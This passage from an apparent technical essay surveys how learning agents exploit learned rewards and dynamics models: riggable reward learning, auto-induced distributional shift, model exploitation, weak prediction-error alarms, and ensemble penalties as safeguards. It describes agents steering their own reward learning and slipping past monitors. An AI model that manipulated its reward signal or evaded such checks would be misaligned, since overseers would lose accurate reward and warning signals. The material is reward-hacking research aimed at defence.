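A policy cannot change a frozen reward model, though the model can still be wrong. If the reward model learns from the policy's behaviour, the policy can affect what the reward model learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while optimising it.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the goal worth more by asking the mother. They call such a process riggable, because the agent's actions change the reward function it expects to end up with.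 If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a settled fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

A learning process can be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip decides whether it plays white or black. It is rewarded for winning, but before the flip it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a win by white, so the process is not riggable. The agent still does better by choosing to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible environments is large enough, a process that is not riggable is equivalent on average to an uninfluenceable one. They also show that an agent in a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is considering in order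 to steer what it learns.

Training the encoder on the policy's latest outputs makes the reward depend on the policy's behaviour, so the policy can in principle influence a reward anchored this way. Whether it learns to use that influence depends on the training algorithm. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very simple tasks in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced" shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in its inputs.

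In one task, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this because each update was based only on the current error. Population-based training sometimes did. It trains several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, which favours copies that have made their own later predictions easier. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also failed some of the tests.

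Krueger and colleagues tried moving each copy between separate environments so that it would not benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple tasks but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

A policy trained only on its current scores would similarly have no direct incentive to manipulate later reward updates. A developer might create that incentive by accident, for example by running several policies with adapting reward models and keeping those with the highest learned reward. The toy experiments demonstrate the mechanism, but only an argument supports extending it to an encoder trained on the policy's outputs.

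### When the policy exploits the dynamics model

If an agent also plans or trains inside its learned dynamics model, it can exploit errors in the predicted dynamics as well as errors in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that accurate prediction does not prevent this. In a task with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, the highest possible return is 100. Even if the model's next-state probabilities are never off by more than 0.1%, it can predict that one policy will return about 9 more than another when it actually returns about 9 less, because the errors add up over many steps. With a discount of 0.9, the highest return is 10 and the corresponding difference is only 0.09.

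*RENEW* describes how a policy can exploit a model learned from a fixed dataset. The model is unreliable where data are thin, and a policy that plans inside it favours those regions if the model's mistakes make them look rewarding. The consequences can be serious outside a simulator. *RENEW* cites a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person.

RENEW concentrates its judgements of physical plausibility where the dynamics model is least certain. It trains three copies of the model, finds states where their predictions of what happens next differ, and has a judge compare imagined transitions from those states. It then repeats the process with the updated model.

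In the experiments, the judge was a program with access to the true dynamics. The table shows how often the model predicted the next state correctly in mazes of different sizes, before and after training on 1,600 judgements.

| Maze | Before repair (%) | States chosen at random (%) | States chosen by disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
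| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 judgements of randomly chosen states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while choosing states by disagreement lowered it to 0.026. However, judgements are an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch. It took about a million judgements to match a model trained on 1,000 real transitions.

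These results show that the repair made predictions more accurate where the model had been uncertain. The main experiments did not train policies in the repaired models, so they do not show how much exploitation the repair prevented. The repair also requires labels, because someone has to judge plausibility.

### Prediction error as an alarm

An auxiliary task might still be useful as a warning sign. If the encoder suddenly predicts the new policy's behaviour badly, that behaviour is probably unfamiliar, and the reward may be wrong about it. But unfamiliar behaviour and wrongly scored behaviour are different things:

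| | Familiar dynamics, low prediction error | Unfamiliar dynamics, high prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | The usual movements, done well | A crawling robot's first successful run |
| Bad behaviour that the reward over-scores | A spoon moving smoothly past the patient's mouth | An arm spinning faster than in any training example |

An alarm based on prediction error would miss the spoon case and flag the successful run. Both cases come from experiments by Tien and colleagues, who did not measure prediction error. In language models, a fluent false answer may be easy to predict token by token, while an original and correct argument is hard to predict. If a developer sets the threshold so that 5% of ordinary behaviour triggers the alarm, it would catch only 5% of the behaviour that exploits a loophole with equally ordinary dynamics.

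The way REED trains its encoder makes prediction error an even weaker warning sign. An encoder that keeps training on the policy's behaviour soon learns to predict it, so the error falls whether or not the reward has been corrected. A frozen copy of the encoder, trained only on the behaviour that people labelled, would be a better detector. The developer would also have to check for representation collapse, which would keep the error low for any behaviour. Penalising the policy for high error could teach it to behave predictably instead of well.

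High prediction error is more useful for deciding what people should look at next. People can approve the successful run and reject the spinning arm. In RENEW, judgements about uncertain states corrected more errors than judgements about random ones, which supports this use for dynamics models. For rewards, the developer should also label some behaviour with low prediction error and high scores, where loopholes like the misplaced spoon would be.

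### Ensembles and penalties on unfamiliar states

Supporters of anchoring can reasonably reply that every learned reward is exploitable to some degree, so an auxiliary objective is useful if it delays exploitation or makes it less harmful. Shang and colleagues' analysis of rare responses shows that the objective only has to correct the errors that the policy reaches before training stops. In Yang and colleagues' optimisation tests, the gold score kept rising with GRM after it had begun to fall with ordinary reward models, which is consistent with such a delay. Other safeguards could then deal with the remaining errors.

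McKinney and colleagues tested one such safeguard, an ensemble of reward networks, in a small two-room grid world where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Many new agents trained with a single reward network did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. When the rewards from five networks were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The ensemble barely changed the original agents' performance. Averaging reduced the spurious high rewards that single networks gave to the seldom-visited outer room.

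In the original loophole example, if one of five reward models over-scores the loophole by 5 and the others score it correctly, the average over-scoring is 1 and the loophole's share at $\beta=1$ is under 3%. If all five over-score it by 5, averaging leaves the share at 60%. Five reward heads on a single anchored encoder are likely to share mistakes, because none of them can use information that the encoder discards. Separate encoders would help more, but the reward models could still make the same mistakes if the encoders' training data all contain the same misleading correlation.

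Developers can also make the policy avoid behaviour on which the models disagree. *RENEW* reviews several versions of this idea for dynamics models. MOPO subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the predicted return, and MOReL stops an imagined trajectory when uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states and actions without measuring uncertainty directly. For a reward ensemble, the corresponding objective would be

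$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,\bar r-k\,s\,\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation between the models, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. If only one of the five models over-scores the loophole, $s$ is 2, and $k=1$ turns an average over-scoring of 1 into a net score of −1. The penalty fails when the models share an error, and it also discourages good behaviour that is new. An auxiliary objective could make it less restrictive by helping the models agree correctly on new behaviour, but it could also make them agree on the same mistake.

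Correcting a reward with feedback can make it more reusable, but the benefit may not last if training continues for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a retraining test like that of McKinney and colleagues. New policies trained from scratch on repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The paper therefore recommends training both for the same amount. A developer who plans to train longer on an anchored reward would need to test it at that length, with fresh judgements of the final policy's behaviour.
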